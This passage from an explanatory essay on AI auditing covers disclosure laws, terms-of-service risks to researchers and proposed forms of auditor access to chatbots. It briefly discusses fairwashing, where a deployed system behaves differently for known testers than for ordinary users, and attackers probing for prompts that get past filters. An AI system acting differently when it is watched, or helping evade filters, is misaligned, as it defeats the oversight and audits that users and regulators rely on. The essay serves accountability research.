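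State and city rules deal mostly with disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report on their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The law does not give outsiders a right to test the developers' systems.

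New York City's rule is narrower and closer to a product test. It requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The auditor normally uses records of the tool's real decisions, and may use test data only if there are too few records. Using real decisions avoids the gap between a test route and the live product, but the auditor still depends on the employer or the tool's vendor for complete records.

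In the UK, the Online Safety Act lets the regulator Ofcom require a platform or search service to demonstrate its algorithms in real time and to run tests while Ofcom watches remotely. This is a strong power, but a company that knows a test is coming can prepare for it. A 2025 law also allows ministers to set up a system for giving independent researchers access to data.

### Terms of service and the risk to researchers

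Consumer terms often make the API easier to audit than the chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted automated use of their chatbots, while paying API customers may send requests by software. A researcher who follows these terms can test the API thousands of times but has to test the chatbot by hand, as Pu and colleagues did.

A researcher who breaks a company's terms of service is unlikely to go to prison. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, and a US federal court held that breaking a website's terms would not by itself violate the main federal anti-hacking law. But a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's accounts. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University team behind Cybersecurity for Democracy, which was collecting political ads from volunteers'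 browsers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, partly over scraping, and a federal judge dismissed the case the following year. A small organisation can spend a great deal of time and money defending itself even if the lawsuit fails.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more in practice, because an auditor who loses an account halfway through a comparison also loses the data. Signatories of the EU's code of practice have accepted part of this proposal by agreeing not to take legal action against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service.

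### Why companies restrict access

Companies have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving access. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users that a researcher had collected through an app. Unlimited automated access would help competitors copy a model by training on its answers, and help attackers search for prompts that get past its filters. Large-scale scraping can slow a service down for other users.

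These reasons apply to some audits more than others. Privacy is a serious objection to handing over chat logs, but a weak one to letting an auditor ask a chatbot invented questions from a blank account. Companies can also use privacy as an excuse. When Facebook blocked the New York researchers, it cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The agency replied that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

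A comparison large enough to detect a small difference may need only about 600 chatbot requests, far too few to copy a frontier model or strain a service with a billion users. A company could allow registered researchers a few thousand automated requests a month and investigate anyone who misused them, for example to collect instructions for making weapons.

### Which kinds of access would help most?

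One proposal is a research API that reproduces the consumer product, with the same system prompt, router, search and filters. It would have let Kirgis and colleagues run hundreds of conversations instead of copying 28 by hand. It would also answer OpenAI's objection to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's API test. But the company would know that every request came from a researcher, which makes fairwashing hard to detect. The API would therefore be useful for measuring behaviour at scale only if auditors could also check a sample of its answers against the product.

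Guaranteed access to the public interface would let auditors check a special research API against what users see. It would cost the company little and wouldn't require it to build anything. Registration could reveal which accounts belong to auditors, though, so the guarantee should also protect researchers who use ordinary accounts without identifying themselves. If a company grants only one kind of access, public interface access is better than a research API, because auditors can compare the interface with the existing developer API but can't verify a research API on its own.

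Companies could easily disclose how they obtained each published score. A useful label would give the model snapshot, system prompt, tools, amount of reasoning, test date, and whether the test used the API or the product. OpenAI already reports some of these details. The label wouldn't show how much API and product results differ, but readers would know when a safety score came from a configuration that no consumer can use.

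If companies told auditors when they changed a model, auditors could avoid some false alarms, such as mistaking OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 for a difference between the API and what users see. Companies may object that they make small changes constantly and that describing a new filter helps people evade it. Instead of giving notice, they could attach a code to each answer that changes whenever the configuration does. If the company applied the code honestly, auditors would know that something had changed without learning what.

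Inside access, the most extensive kind, lets auditors examine a model's internal workings, retrain it or read its documentation. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries will miss problems that inside access could reveal. It suggests providing this access on secure premises or through restricted software, so that the model's weights never leave the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) also calls for secure access to non-public information, and proposes graded levels of assurance so that the public can tell a brief audit from a deep one.

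Two-source audits would probably benefit most from ordinary internal material: system prompts, routing rules, update history and logs of live answers. Auditors could check that this material comes from the live product by comparing it with answers they had collected independently or, perhaps eventually, by using cryptographic proofs.

Inside access is the hardest to provide safely, because a leak could expose private conversations or the model itself. It makes the most sense for regulators and a few approved auditors who are investigating a serious discrepancy. Ordinary researchers can find such a discrepancy with a few hundred protected requests to the public interface.
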